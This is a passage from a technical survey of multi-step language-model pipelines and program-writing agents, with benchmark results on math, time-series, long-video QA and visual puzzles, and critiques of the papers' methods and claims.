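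To test whether a longer prompt helped regardless of its content, the team gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with all but at most one word blanked out. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, yet accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points. This is good evidence that the content mattered, though the team ran no placebo on MATH-500, where the tax was largest. They also didn't let the strict pipeline use the extra tokens for something else, such as a second attempt.

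Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three-quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it. Bu's group had predicted that half would recover at least 30%, but it did not for any of the three models. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem with one condition missing is often impossible to solve, so most of the benefit appears only when the last few words are shown.

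### Asking for the relationships

The instruction to the first step had a large effect. In a separate three-step pipeline, the team varied what the step had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in percentage points was:

| Passed to the next step | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus the relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

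Adding the words "every relationship stated between them" to the instruction to write a list reduced the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. In the marbles problem, the list would now include "Anna has 12 more than Ben" and "12 and 40 are a difference and a total". The same change lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. A lower tax means that the original problem adds less, which doesn't necessarily mean that the pipeline is more accurate. Here it suggests that the list now contained most of what the later steps needed.

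The effect also depends on the prompts' wording. Rewriting the three-step prompts without mathematical vocabulary removed much of the accuracy loss from the bare list. In a four-step pipeline, the same kind of rewriting left most of the loss in place, and gemma-3-12B's loss rose from 35.5 points to 45.0.

If only one step can include the problem again, it should be the step after information is lost. In a pipeline that lost information between its second and third steps, giving gemma-3-12B the problem again at the third step recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 accuracy points available. Giving it the problem at the second step instead lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, probably because that step still passed on the same sparse list. Including the problem at the third step worked better for all seven models on both benchmarks.

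### A rule that failed

Finding where a pipeline loses information is harder. Bu and colleagues had registered a rule for predicting this from the prompts alone. They expected a step to do worse if it received a condensed list and had to write down expressions without any reasoning, but not if it could reason step by step, because it could then work out what was missing from the list.

They recorded seven predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of these tested the rule against a simpler one based only on what the earlier step passed on. The rule got three of the four wrong, and the fourth test was void. In one pipeline, two steps received equally condensed lists, and the step that was allowed to reason lost more on all four models. For gemma-3-12B, it lost 46.0 points, while the other step lost 9.0. Being allowed to reason doesn't help much if the necessary fact is missing. However,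 the step that was allowed to reason was also the one that solved the problem, so the test can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the task.

The failure shows that reading a pipeline may not reveal its weak point. These prompts are short and in plain English, yet even their writers could not tell from the text which step would suffer. They now recommend giving the problem back to one step at a time and measuring the change. Like the module tests on ViperGPT, this requires changing the pipeline and running it again, which a reader cannot do with a trace alone.

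### How far the tax applies to programs

The steps in this experiment are prompts, not parts of a generated program. When a model generates a program, it reads the whole question before writing any code, and Python does the calculation instead of another language model. A program also keeps earlier results in variables, while the strict pipeline discards everything except the last message. The measured drop in accuracy therefore includes the effect of losing earlier results as well as the original problem, and a program would usually keep those results.

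The closest parallel is a module that receives only its own sub-question, such as `verify` in the fact-checking example. A fragment like "She won it three years later" makes no sense by itself, unlike "Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen", and would be useless as a search query. Bu's group mentions two studies of this problem in fact-checking: *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025), which weighs the accuracy gained by splitting a claim against the noise that splitting introduces, and *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025), which checks each fragment together with its original context.

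In visual programs, the last step often receives the original question, as ViperGPT's `select_answer` does. But evidence is lost between steps, and repeating the question won't restore it. Repeating the question can even make results worse, as in MoReVQA's reasoning stage, which worked better with a simplified question.

The size of the tax may not carry over to other tasks or larger models either. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the models have between 1 and 24 billion parameters. Larger models might pass on better summaries. On a simple task with letters, the tax for two models was smaller than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B's tax was 7.5 points, compared with 27.0 on MATH-500.

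An earlier study of ordinary question answering also found a smaller loss of accuracy. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of answering with one Claude model. According to Bu and colleagues, accuracy averaged 86.0% when the model reasoned in one piece, 85.6% when it wrote and answered sub-questions in one context, and 81.8% when it answered each sub-question in a separate context. The last change lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, though it also increased the number of calls. The study's title, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, suggests that the researchers thought the steps had become more faithful as the answers became less accurate. For questions in words, a loss of a few points seems more likely than a loss of 40.

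### A fixed workflow around a capable model

Keeping steps separate may also hurt performance on tasks where the answer draws on a whole analysis. In *TimeSage-MT*, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this with conversations about time series (measurements taken over time, such as hourly electricity use or daily share prices). Their benchmark has 240 tasks and 2,680 turns of dialogue. The easiest tasks are to describe the data, and the hardest end in a decision, such as whether to buy, hold or sell.

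They compared four set-ups on the same 100 tasks. The model could answer directly, write and run Python, or write Python with access to 226 ready-made analysis routines. In the fourth set-up, a system called TimeSage put the model into a fixed workflow. A planner chooses routines for each turn, ordinary software checks the plan, runs it and checks the results, and a reporter writes the reply. Only the planner and the reporter use the language model. Overall scores, out of 100, were:

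| Set-up | Qwen-3.5-122B | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.63 | 14.96 |
| Python | 37.20 | 39.42 |
| Python with routines | 37.58 | 44.94 |
| TimeSage workflow | 38.23 | 41.50 |

The jump from direct answers to Python is smaller than it looks, because a direct answer contains no code and automatically gets zero for code correctness. The average of the other three scores that apply to every task (numerical accuracy, factual verification and quality of analysis) rose from 18.2 to 24.2 for Codex, but only from 22.0 to 22.6 for Qwen.

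Programs that ran could also give wrong numbers. On the full benchmark, six models scored between 72 and 79 for code correctness but only between 15 and 18 for numerical accuracy. Half of the code score is for running without an error, so a program can earn that half with the wrong method or settings.

The workflow raised Qwen's overall score by 0.65 points, too little to count as a clear improvement on 100 tasks, and lowered Codex's by 3.45 points. The separate scores changed much more:

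| Score | Qwen, routines | Qwen, workflow | Codex, routines | Codex, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical accuracy | 15.97 | 22.54 | 17.33 | 19.54 |
| Factual verification | 20.66 | 23.33 | 18.60 | 26.46 |
| Analytical quality | 30.29 | 35.04 | 60.63 | 40.79 |
| Decision making | 63.48 | 35.28 | 75.64 | 51.61 |
| Code correctness | 76.26 | 71.15 | 77.29 | 76.06 |

In Kong and colleagues' detailed results, the workflow raised Codex's scores for numerical accuracy by 2.21 points and for factual verification by 7.85, but lowered its scores for analysis and decisions. This contradicts their statement that the workflow lowered all of Codex's scores.

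They suggest that a workflow keeps weaker models tied to the data but limits how flexibly they can respond. They add that Codex already runs inside a command-line agent that does its own planning, so a second layer of planning may conflict with it. That could explain why the quality of the analysis fell for Codex and rose for Qwen, but not why both models' decisions got worse. Decisions fell by 24.03 points for Codex and by 28.20 for Qwen, which didn't run inside such an agent.

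Another possible cause is information lost between the steps. A reporter that receives only the results of selected routines may have the right averages and forecasts but too little of the surrounding analysis to weigh them against each other. The benchmark doesn't test this, though giving the reporter everything the planner received would be an easy way to do so. The evidence on decisions is also thin, since only 25 of the 100 tasks ended in a decision and a language model, GPT-5.4, graded them. It may have given higher grades to the fuller replies that an unconstrained model writes. Still, the workflow improved the numbers and made the decisions worse for both models, and a decision based on a whole analysis is closer to a holistic question than a forecast or an average is.

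## Long videos: choosing when to write a program

TimeSage runs the same workflow on every turn of a conversation, whether or not the question needs it. The alternative is routing, or deciding for each question whether to answer directly or write a program. Tang's group trained a model to do this for charts and gained little accuracy. Long videos leave more room for improvement, because a model can process only a fraction of the frames. The long part of the Video-MME benchmark has 900 questions about videos that average 41 minutes. *MoHA* (2026) gives its direct-answer baseline at most 128 evenly spaced frames, or one every 19 seconds for an average video. A sign visible for five seconds would fall between two frames about three times out of four. The same limit allows a frame every 1.5 seconds on the three-minute videos of the Video-Holmes benchmark, where direct answers were more competitive.

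### Confidence as the switch

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Fast-and-Slow Visual Program Reasoning for Long-Form VideoQA*, route questions by how confident a video model is in its own answer. In the first version of their system, a text model writes the programs and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers questions about the frames. In the January 2026 revision, renamed VideoPro, one trained video model does both. They define the confidence of an answer with m tokens (pieces of text) as

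Conf = exp( (1/m) Σ_t log p(a_t | V, Q, a_<t) )

Here V is the video, Q is the question, and p is the probability the model gave to token a_t given the tokens before it. The confidence is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the confidence is the probability of that letter.

To check whether confidence predicts accuracy, the team sampled 200 questions from each of three benchmarks.

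| Benchmark | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Video-MME | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| LVBench | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The system accepts a direct answer only if its confidence is above 0.75. All three average confidence scores for right answers are below that, so the system probably runs a program for many questions it had already answered correctly. This takes extra time but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.75 improved accuracy by more than 3%, and raising it further lowered accuracy. The team measured confidence on the same benchmarks they used for testing, so 0.75 may suit those benchmarks better than others.

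The same number determines the labels in the training data, where a question counts as easy if the video model answers it correctly with a confidence above 0.75, and as difficult otherwise. For the first version, GPT-4.1 wrote programs for questions from CG-Bench, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions about videos. The team kept the programs that reached the right answer and trained the text model on 5,000 varied examples. They also changed settings, such as how many clips a search returns, and kept the variants that gave the right answer. These extra attempts let in more programs that reached the right answer by luck, as with the five programs that Hu's group sampled. Like Tang's chart model, VideoPro is also trained with a reward.

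In the first version, the text model predicts from a question's wording and the video's length whether the question is easy. If so, the video model answers directly, and the system writes a program only if confidence in that answer is too low. Otherwise, the text model writes a program straight away. The program can search ten-second clips or subtitles for a phrase, cut the video to a time range, detect objects, read text on the screen, and send selected frames to the video model with a question. If the program crashes, the first version uses the video model's direct answer. VideoPro instead revises programs that crash or return a low-confidence answer.

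This method answers directly when the model is confident and writes a program when it isn't, whatever the type of question. It treats a question about the mood of a whole film the same way as one about the colour of a car. It can therefore write a search program for a question about the whole video, even though no single clip contains the answer.

### Programs for every question, or only for some

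The most informative results for VideoPro compare four strategies. The times are for Video-MME.

| Strategy | Video-MME, long | LVBench | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56.3 | 40.2 | 2.1 |
| Program for every question | 66.7 | 46.4 | 8.2 |
| Routing | 66.8 | 48.1 | 5.2 |
| Routing with revision | 68.8 | 49.7 | 7.1 |

Writing a program for every question was more accurate than answering directly, by 10.4 points on Video-MME and 6.2 points on LVBench, whose videos average 68 minutes. Min's group had found that on shorter videos, generated programs were less accurate than answering from captions.

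However, the direct-answer scores are identical to those of the untrained model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The other three rows come from a model the team had trained on questions about videos, so the 10.4 points combine the effects of writing programs and of training. The programs can also read subtitles, which may contain the answer when the frames don't. A fairer comparison would have the trained model answer every question directly, with the subtitles in its prompt.

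The first version gives a cleaner comparison because the team trained only the text model and left Qwen2.5-VL-7B unchanged. The table also includes Qwen with retrieval, which searches for relevant material before answering but doesn't write a program.

| System | Video-MME, long | LVBench | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 57.6 | 44.8 | 56.7 |
| With retrieval | 58.2 | 47.2 | 58.4 |
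| First version, with routing | 62.2 | 50.4 | 62.2 |

The gain is 4.6 to 5.6 points over direct answers and 3.2 to 4.0 points over retrieval. The first version had only 64 frames for each call to the video model, while the direct answers had 128. These results are good evidence that programs help on long videos, but the benefit may be closer to five points than to ten.

Routing added only 0.1 points to VideoPro's score on Video-MME, or about one question out of 900. If the model writes the same programs with and without routing, the scores can differ only on the questions that routing answers directly. Direct answers and programs must therefore have been about equally accurate on those questions, and skipping the programs reduced the average time by 37%. On LVBench, routing added 1.7 points, or about 26 questions, so direct answers were somewhat more accurate than programs on the questions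 it answered directly there.

Revision raised accuracy by another 2.0 points on Video-MME and 1.6 on LVBench, but added back 1.9 of the 3.0 seconds that routing had saved. The comparison doesn't include a version that writes a program for every question and also uses revision, so the highest scores may not depend on routing.

Li and colleagues also report accuracy separately for the questions that the first version answered directly and those it answered with a program. Across Video-MME videos of all lengths, direct answers were right on 79.3% of 1,611 questions and programs on 48.9% of 1,089. The system used programs for the questions it found difficult, so this gap doesn't show that programs are less accurate. A fair comparison would also need the accuracy of direct answers on those same 1,089 questions, which is missing.

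### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold can catch a wrong answer only when the model gives it low confidence. In one printed failure, the question was what the main character of an hour-long video sees through a window after someone takes her to a utility room. The video model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, so the system accepted it and never searched for the scene.

A program can be just as overconfident. Another question asked how many doors had coloured lights 29 seconds into a video. Shortened, the program was:

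```
frames = trim_around(video, 29, intervals=16, num_frames=16)
# detect the doors, count them in each frame, keep the maximum
answer = query_mc(frames, question, choices)
```

The comment summarises a sensible plan, but the final answer came from `query_mc`, which has the video model choose an option. The printed prompt for that call contains the question but no count. The model chose wrongly with a confidence of 0.94, so a rule that revises only low-confidence answers would not have changed its answer. Li's group attributes the error to the model's weak counting. A reader who saw only the plan and the confidence would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

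Confidence was more useful for choosing among several runs of a program. The team varied settings such as the number of clips and frames, then took the answer with the highest confidence. On LongVideoBench questions routed to programs, this raised accuracy from 44.7% to 47.1%. Taking the most common answer instead gave 44.4%, so the extra runs helped only when confidence was used to choose among them.

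### Searching in several rounds

VideoPro revises a program only when something seems to have gone wrong, whereas *HPP* (Hierarchical Programmatic Probing; Rauf, Hasssan and Slabaugh, 2026) routinely has a language model write code in several rounds. The model starts with the question, basic facts about the video such as its length, and a variable that contains any subtitles. It writes Python, reads the printed output, and decides what to run next. In the main tests, GPT-5-mini wrote the code, and a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered its questions about selected frames.

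HPP first divides the video into shots. Compressed video files store some frames in full and the rest as changes from other frames. HPP uses the full frames as provisional boundaries, merges neighbouring shots that look alike, and can group the shots into scenes. This is much cheaper than captioning the video. To find a shot s that matches a search phrase q, it calculates

score(q, s) = α · MaxSim(q, s) + (1 − α) · Sim(q, s)

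Sim compares the whole phrase with an average of the shot's frames. MaxSim compares individual words with individual frames, takes the best match for each frame, and averages the results. MaxSim should help distinguish birds flying over water from birds flying over a desert, which look similar on average. The number α sets the balance between Sim and MaxSim.

The main example is a question about the order of four scenes in a 20-minute history documentary. HPP divided the video into 169 scenes, and the language model searched for each description separately. The vision model confirmed an orange-bordered screen in scene 8 and yellow letters on a purple background in scene 30. It rejected two candidates for a black-and-white photograph before accepting scene 67, and several candidates for a white-haired man before accepting scene 152. In total, it inspected 68 of the video's 33,909 frames.

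HPP chose the option marked correct, in which the man comes third and the photograph last. But the printed steps imply the opposite order, since scene 67 comes before scene 152. The printed trace is shortened, so HPP may have found a later photograph in a step that the figure leaves out. The steps as printed don't support the correct answer, though, and a reader can see this by comparing the two scene numbers.

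The language model that writes the code has a large effect on accuracy. On 600 questions from LongVideoBench, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 57.4% alone. With the same vision model, HPP scored 59.2% when a MiniMax model wrote the code, 68.3% with Kimi-K2.6, and 76.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. Rauf's group concludes that better coding ability leads to better video understanding, which is plausible, but these language models also differ in general knowledge and reasoning. The baseline is the small vision model, not GPT-5-mini or Claude answering from the frames, so part of the gain may come simply from adding a much stronger model.

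The team also removed parts of the system, using 120 questions about the benchmark's longest videos.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vision model alone | 30.5 |
| HPP without the vision model | 29.2 |
| HPP without semantic search | 46.2 |
| HPP without structured functions | 48.9 |
| HPP without either | 48.9 |
| Full HPP | 63.7 |
| Full HPP, 8B vision model | 66.2 |
| Full HPP, 8B vision model and GPT-5 | 68.3 |

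Without the vision model, GPT-5-mini could still read the subtitles and guess, but its accuracy was only 29.2%. HPP's answers on this set therefore depend heavily on visual evidence, unlike many of PaLM 2's answers on EgoSchema. The 30.5% for the vision model alone is less informative because the team ran it with HPP's settings for short clips, which allow eight frames, spaced more than seven minutes apart in an hour-long video.

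Without search and the structured functions, which help the language model sample and zoom in on parts of the video, HPP still scored 18.4 points above the vision model alone, more than half of its full gain. With 120 questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so small differences mean little. Accuracy was also surprisingly sensitive to the balance in the search formula. The best setting scored 63.7%, but another scored 53.9%, below both MaxSim alone (54.8%) and Sim alone (57.9%).

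Rauf and colleagues observed that the language model sometimes adopts a wrong hypothesis early and then confirms it with biased questions. It may also repeat nearly identical searches, or lose track of the question as output accumulates. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, try to prevent the first problem in VideoXAgent, an agent that calls ready-made tools instead of writing a program. They instruct its vision tools to treat each question as a hypothesis and to list the visible evidence separately from the answer and any uncertainty. Removing these instructions lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.6% on 150 questions, a difference of only about four questions. The separate evidence would be useful to a reader even if the instructions didn't improve accuracy.

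### When the direct model is stronger

The benefit of searching seems to shrink as the vision model improves. When Kimi-K2.6 wrote the code, HPP scored 70.3% using the two-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model InternVL3.5, compared with 57.4% for a direct answer, a gain of 12.9 points (printed as 10.9 in the paper). With the 38-billion-parameter version, HPP scored 73.5% and the direct answer 65.7%, a gain of 7.8 points.

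VideoXAgent no longer had an accuracy advantage on the long part of Video-MME. It scored 85.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main vision tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.2% when it answered directly, a difference of about ten questions. The agent used a context of 51,000 tokens, compared with about 179,000 for Gemini's direct answers, but the agent's figure doesn't count every token processed over the whole run.

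HPP also saves the most tokens on long videos. Rauf's group calculates that an hour of video, sampled once a second at 300 tokens per frame, takes 1.08 million tokens. HPP used up to 16 times fewer tokens than this kind of sampling on the longest and hardest tasks, but slightly more on clips of up to a minute. For a strong vision model, saving tokens may therefore be a better reason to search than improving accuracy.

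### Questions about the whole video

HPP's results on the MLVU benchmark are the most direct evidence in this literature on holistic questions. MLVU groups its tasks by whether they depend on the whole video, one detail or several details. The table compares a two-billion-parameter vision model answering alone with the same model answering within HPP.

| Type | Task | Vision model alone | HPP | Change |
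|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Topic reasoning | 81.4 | 79.8 | −1.6 |
| Holistic | Anomaly recognition | 63.5 | 64.5 | +1.0 |
| One detail | Finding a planted detail | 63.1 | 70.4 | +7.3 |
| One detail | Reasoning about first-person video | 50.3 | 60.8 | +10.5 |
| One detail | Plot questions | 56.2 | 70.9 | +14.7 |
| Several details | Order of actions | 36.7 | 81.1 | +44.4 |
| Several details | Counting actions | 21.8 | 53.9 | +32.1 |

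HPP gained between 7 and 44 points on every task that depends on details, but its scores barely changed on the two holistic tasks, which cover topics and anomalies. The scores are consistent with a test of 263 topic questions and 200 anomaly questions. If those counts are right, HPP got four fewer topic questions right and two more anomaly questions right, and these changes are too small to show that it did better or worse on either task.

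The gains on questions about order and counting make sense because code can divide these tasks into searches and combine the results exactly. For example, to count how often people stomp grapes in a video, the language model searched for several phrases, such as "feet in grapes" and "wine press", then merged results that had the same start and end times. Questions about what a video is about are harder to turn into a list of searches, and the vision model could already answer most of them from a sample of frames.

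Topic reasoning had the least room for improvement, since the vision model already scored 81.4% alone. But lack of room can't explain the result for anomaly recognition, where the vision model got more than a third of the answers wrong and HPP gained only one point. HPP also had GPT-5-mini to help with reasoning, but if that alone explained its gains, we would expect some improvement on the holistic tasks too.

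Two tasks are still a narrow basis for a conclusion about holistic questions. An anomaly such as a fight may last only a few seconds in a long recording, so recognising it might be closer to a search, although MLVU classes the task as holistic. All the questions are also multiple choice, and picking a topic from a list is much easier than explaining how a character changes over a film.

The comparison of VideoPro's four strategies gives only overall scores for LVBench, so it can't show whether programs helped with that benchmark's summarisation questions. Yang and colleagues break down results by question type for 472 questions from the Video-MME-v2 benchmark. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as both planner and vision tool, their agent scored 41.6 on the benchmark's main measure, compared with 38.5 for Gemini's direct answers. Agents scored highest on the order of events and on reasoning about time,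 while direct answers from another model, Seed-2.0-pro, remained competitive on understanding complex plots. Yang's group rejects the claim that agents do better on every kind of question. The pattern is similar to HPP's, but ten of the categories have only 24 questions each, so one answer changes a category's score by about four points.

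## Coding agents: programs written while looking at the results

When working on a long video, HPP's language model read the output of each piece of code before deciding what to run next. Coding agents work this way on all kinds of tasks. Because many models now accept images, the output can also be an edited picture, such as an enlarged crop or a photograph with more contrast.

### A plan and a run

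Take the photograph of the bus depot at night from the first section. The program written in advance finds no buses and returns 0. A coding agent might proceed as in this invented run:

| Round | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find(image, "bus")` | no crops |
| 2 | `show(brighten(image))` | a brighter photograph |
| 3 | `crops = [cut(image, b) for b in boxes]`, with four boxes typed in | four crops |
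| 4 | `sum(ask(c, "Is this bus yellow?") == "yes" for c in crops)` | 2 |

The agent recovers from a failure that the fixed plan did not account for. But the model typed the numbers for the four boxes in round 3 itself, after looking at the brighter photograph. The code doesn't show why the model identified these four shapes as buses, whether it missed a fifth, or why it brightened the picture instead of, say, making the detector less strict. The model may write a sentence of explanation between rounds, but the next piece of code doesn't have to follow from it.

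When the plan is written in advance, every decision is either in the code or inside a module. An agent's run has more code and output to read, and the language model also makes a decision between each piece of code and the next.

Some real runs went wrong in those gaps. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) describes agents trying to reassemble a photograph cut into 16 shuffled pieces. One agent's first comparison of the pieces' edges failed because the edges had different lengths. It resized the pieces, tried again, and printed 30 pairs of edges that might belong together. A fixed program with the same mistake would have crashed. But the agent then stopped calculating, typed in complete layouts by hand, drew them, and submitted the last one, which was wrong. A reader can check the 30 pairs, but no code connects them to the layout. A second agent printed the three best neighbours to the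 right of each piece and below it, then also typed in its layouts by hand.

### Results that a model can read

Looking at the output helps only if the model can interpret it. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini often could not. They gave it a depth map, an image in which brightness represents distance, and asked it to order regions of the picture from near to far. As the grid of regions became finer, the agreement between its order and the true order fell towards zero.

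Their remedy is to rewrite each tool's output as a short structured text, which they call a Perception Program. Despite the name, nothing runs it. For a depth map, the method divides the image into a grid and lists the centre of each cell and its lowest and highest depth value. It also states which of two neighbouring cells is in front if their average depths differ by more than a small margin. Part of such a text might look like this, with higher values for nearer surfaces:

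```
cell 2: centre (500, 167), depth 0.62 to 0.71
cell 3: centre (833, 167), depth 0.20 to 0.34
cell 2 is in front of cell 3
```

Janjua and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 41.35% to 86.47% on reasoning about several views of a scene, and from 52.42% to 81.45% on comparing the depths of marked points. The fairest baseline is giving the model the same tool's output as an image, because only the form of the information differs. The average gain over that baseline was 19.48% for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

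In some tasks, the rewriting does part of the work as well as translating. In one, the model must choose which of four points in a second image matches a point in the first. The rewritten text lists a similarity score for each of the four, so the model only has to pick the highest. In a jigsaw task with two candidate pieces, the text lists how well each piece's edges fit. Much of the gain on such tasks may come from the tool having nearly solved them already.

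A person can also read the text more easily than a depth map, but the text leaves out a lot. For motion between two images, it records only whether each cell moved left or right on average. If one object in a cell moves left and another moves right, the cell still gets a single word, and neither the model nor a person reading the text can tell that anything is missing.

### Accuracy with and without code

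Liu's group measured how much writing code in rounds helps one current model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used four benchmarks with 2,960 test questions in 69 task families. TIR-Bench includes jigsaws, mazes and rotated pictures, and MIRA includes mirrored clocks and rolling dice. GameQA asks about screens from games such as Pac-Man, and PuzzleVQA asks about patterns of shapes, colours and numbers.

| System | TIR-Bench | MIRA | GameQA | PuzzleVQA | Average |
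|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.9 | 33.3 | 68.3 | 93.6 | 61.0 |
| Agent with code and visual tools | 62.9 | 37.2 | 73.3 | 93.7 | 66.8 |
| Agent with learned advice (XSkill) | 68.9 | 42.4 | 78.4 | 96.9 | 71.7 |
| VisualCoding | 76.3 | 47.1 | 82.5 | 98.6 | 76.1 |

The agent beat direct answers by 5.8 points on average, but the gain depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 92.0% on working out how far to turn a rotated picture back, and from 52.2% to 80.6% on word searches. It stayed at 24.1% on reading measuring instruments. On TIR-Bench's mazes, the agent got one fewer question right out of 80 than direct answering did. It solved four of the 80 jigsaws, compared with one for direct answering.

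### VisualCoding: a tested program for each kind of task

VisualCoding goes back to writing the program in advance, but unlike ViperGPT, it uses the same program for a whole family of questions and tests and revises it on labelled examples first.

Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the program using ordinary Python and a library of 30 functions, such as ones that measure colours or separate an image into connected regions. The system runs the program on all the training examples for that family. It then shows Gemini which answers were right, where the program crashed, and some of the intermediate images, and Gemini revises the code. For the jigsaws, the first version solved 35 of 40 training puzzles. The second tried starting the assembly from every piece and solved 37. The fourth changed how it compared edges and solved only 18, so the system rejected it. The sixth built many complete layouts, scored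 each by the mismatch along all its joins, and solved 39. The system kept this version, which then solved 76 of the 80 test puzzles.

Although a jigsaw's solution depends on the whole picture, code suits the task because Python can calculate how well a complete layout fits. There is no similar calculation for judging whether a photograph looks posed.

Each program also returns diagnostics, such as how strongly a pattern repeats. From these, the system fits a scope rule that decides when to trust the program. Let c_i be 1 if the program answers training example i correctly, and s_i be 1 if the answer is valid and the rule accepts it. The system looks for the rule that accepts the most examples,

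maximise Σ s_i, subject to Σ s_i c_i / Σ s_i ≥ τ and Σ s_i ≥ n

where τ is the lowest acceptable accuracy and n the smallest acceptable number of examples. In the stricter of two tiers, τ is 0.95 and n is 3. The looser tier accepts an accuracy of 0.50, but only if the program does better than the agent would. In either tier, the rule must also accept at least half of the family's training examples before the system will use the program.

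On a new question, the system runs the program and returns its answer if the answer is valid and within scope. If the program crashes or its answer fails this check, the agent starts from scratch without seeing the program's output. For families with no usable program, the agent receives written advice based on earlier attempts. This advice adds only 0.3 points on TIR-Bench and 0.8 on MIRA.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system used programs in 27 of the 69 families. On TIR-Bench, programs answered 268 of the 746 questions, or 36%. In four of the TIR-Bench families, programs answered all 250 questions and got 241 right.

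A bad program can still pass the checks. In a MIRA family called "puzzle", the program answered all 17 test questions and got four right, while the agent alone got nine. That family had at most ten training examples, so the rule may have been based on very few successes. A program that is right 60% of the time would get four out of four right about 13% of the time, and the system tries many candidates. Liu and colleagues caution that passing their acceptance tests doesn't guarantee a gain on new questions, because the search has already used the training examples.

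The averages also depend heavily on a few families. On TIR-Bench, VisualCoding answered 100 more questions correctly than the agent with code and tools, and 72 of these were jigsaws. XSkill is a fairer comparison because it also learns from the training examples. Without the jigsaws, XSkill would have led VisualCoding on TIR-Bench by 76.9% to 74.0%.

### Keeping the result away from the model

Liu's group also took the finished programs and changed only how the agent received them.

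| What the agent receives | TIR-Bench | Its jigsaws | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure in words | 69.4 | 33.8 | 44.4 |
| The code, to call if it chooses | 73.2 | 72.5 | 44.9 |
| The program's result, to use in its answer | 75.5 | 92.5 | 45.5 |
| Nothing: the system returns the result | 76.3 | 95.0 | 47.1 |

Accuracy was highest when the model never saw the result. The other versions were less accurate partly because agents didn't use the tools they had. On the mirrored clocks, for example, the agent called the supplied program for only 10% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 100% to 70%.

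The third row isolates the last step, since the model already had the program's answer and only had to respond. Across the two benchmarks, the model changed 17 right answers into wrong ones and corrected five wrong ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The loss in accuracy is small, but it is evidence against ending every program with a call to a language model, as ViperGPT and ENTER do with `select_answer`.

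Returning the result directly also makes the steps faithful, but nobody checks the result, and the five corrections disappear along with the 17 mistakes.

The stored programs also work with other models. The average rose from 34.7% to 63.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 43.4% to 68.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Gemini model. On the jigsaws, Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 95.0%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models did no reasoning on the questions within scope, so these gains don't mean that their reasoning improved.

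VisualCoding requires each question's family to be identified, and it had about 21 labelled examples per family on average. It has to leave new kinds of question to the agent, whereas ViperGPT could attempt them.

### Programs that draw the answer

*Solve Vision with Code* tests coding agents on VBVR-Pro-Bench, a benchmark designed for models that generate video. Each task has a picture and an instruction, such as to move a figure along the shortest path through a grid, and the answer is a short video of the instruction being carried out. The agents wrote programs that drew the video frame by frame. They had one attempt and 30 minutes per task, and could not use any model that generates images or video. The benchmark's software scored each video from 0 to 1 against the known solution. The table shows averages over 500 tasks, five from each of 100 families, except for time, which is a median.

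| System | Score | Actions per task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-6 Astra | 0.923 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.894 | 9.2 | 105 |
| Gemini CLI, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.893 | 25.3 | 218 |
| Best video model | 0.670 | – | – |

The best video model had trained on the benchmark's own families, with the scoring software providing its reward. The next best video model scored 0.562, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.309. Of the 23 agents that used open-weight models, the best used GLM-5 and scored 0.572. Many of the others scored close to zero because they rarely or never produced a video, and four never ran any code.

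The agents' lead over the best video model was smallest on tasks about transforming objects, where the model scored 0.840 and the agents scored between 0.884 and 0.933. It was largest on perception tasks, where the model scored only 0.488. The scenes in the perception tasks probably favour the agents, because software drew them in flat colours and exact shapes that a few lines of code can locate and measure. Photographs are harder to analyse this way. In BVB, another benchmark the paper mentions, agents rebuild real indoor videos as animated 3D scenes, and the best configuration preserved only about half of the facts about space and time in the original video.

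The comparison is also uneven, since an agent can inspect and revise its work for half an hour while a video model produces one sample. It can't show whether a model does better with code than with a direct answer, because nobody asked GPT-6 Astra or the others to state the solution in words.

The three agents reached similar scores in very different ways. Codex usually looked at the picture, made a few measurements and wrote the whole program in one go. It checked its finished video on 13.8% of tasks, while Claude Code did so on 94.0%. Gemini CLI opened the picture on only 2% of tasks and instead ran an average of 17 small pixel measurements per task. Codex's sessions are therefore the shortest to read, but they also record the least about how it found the answer.

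### Answers typed into the code

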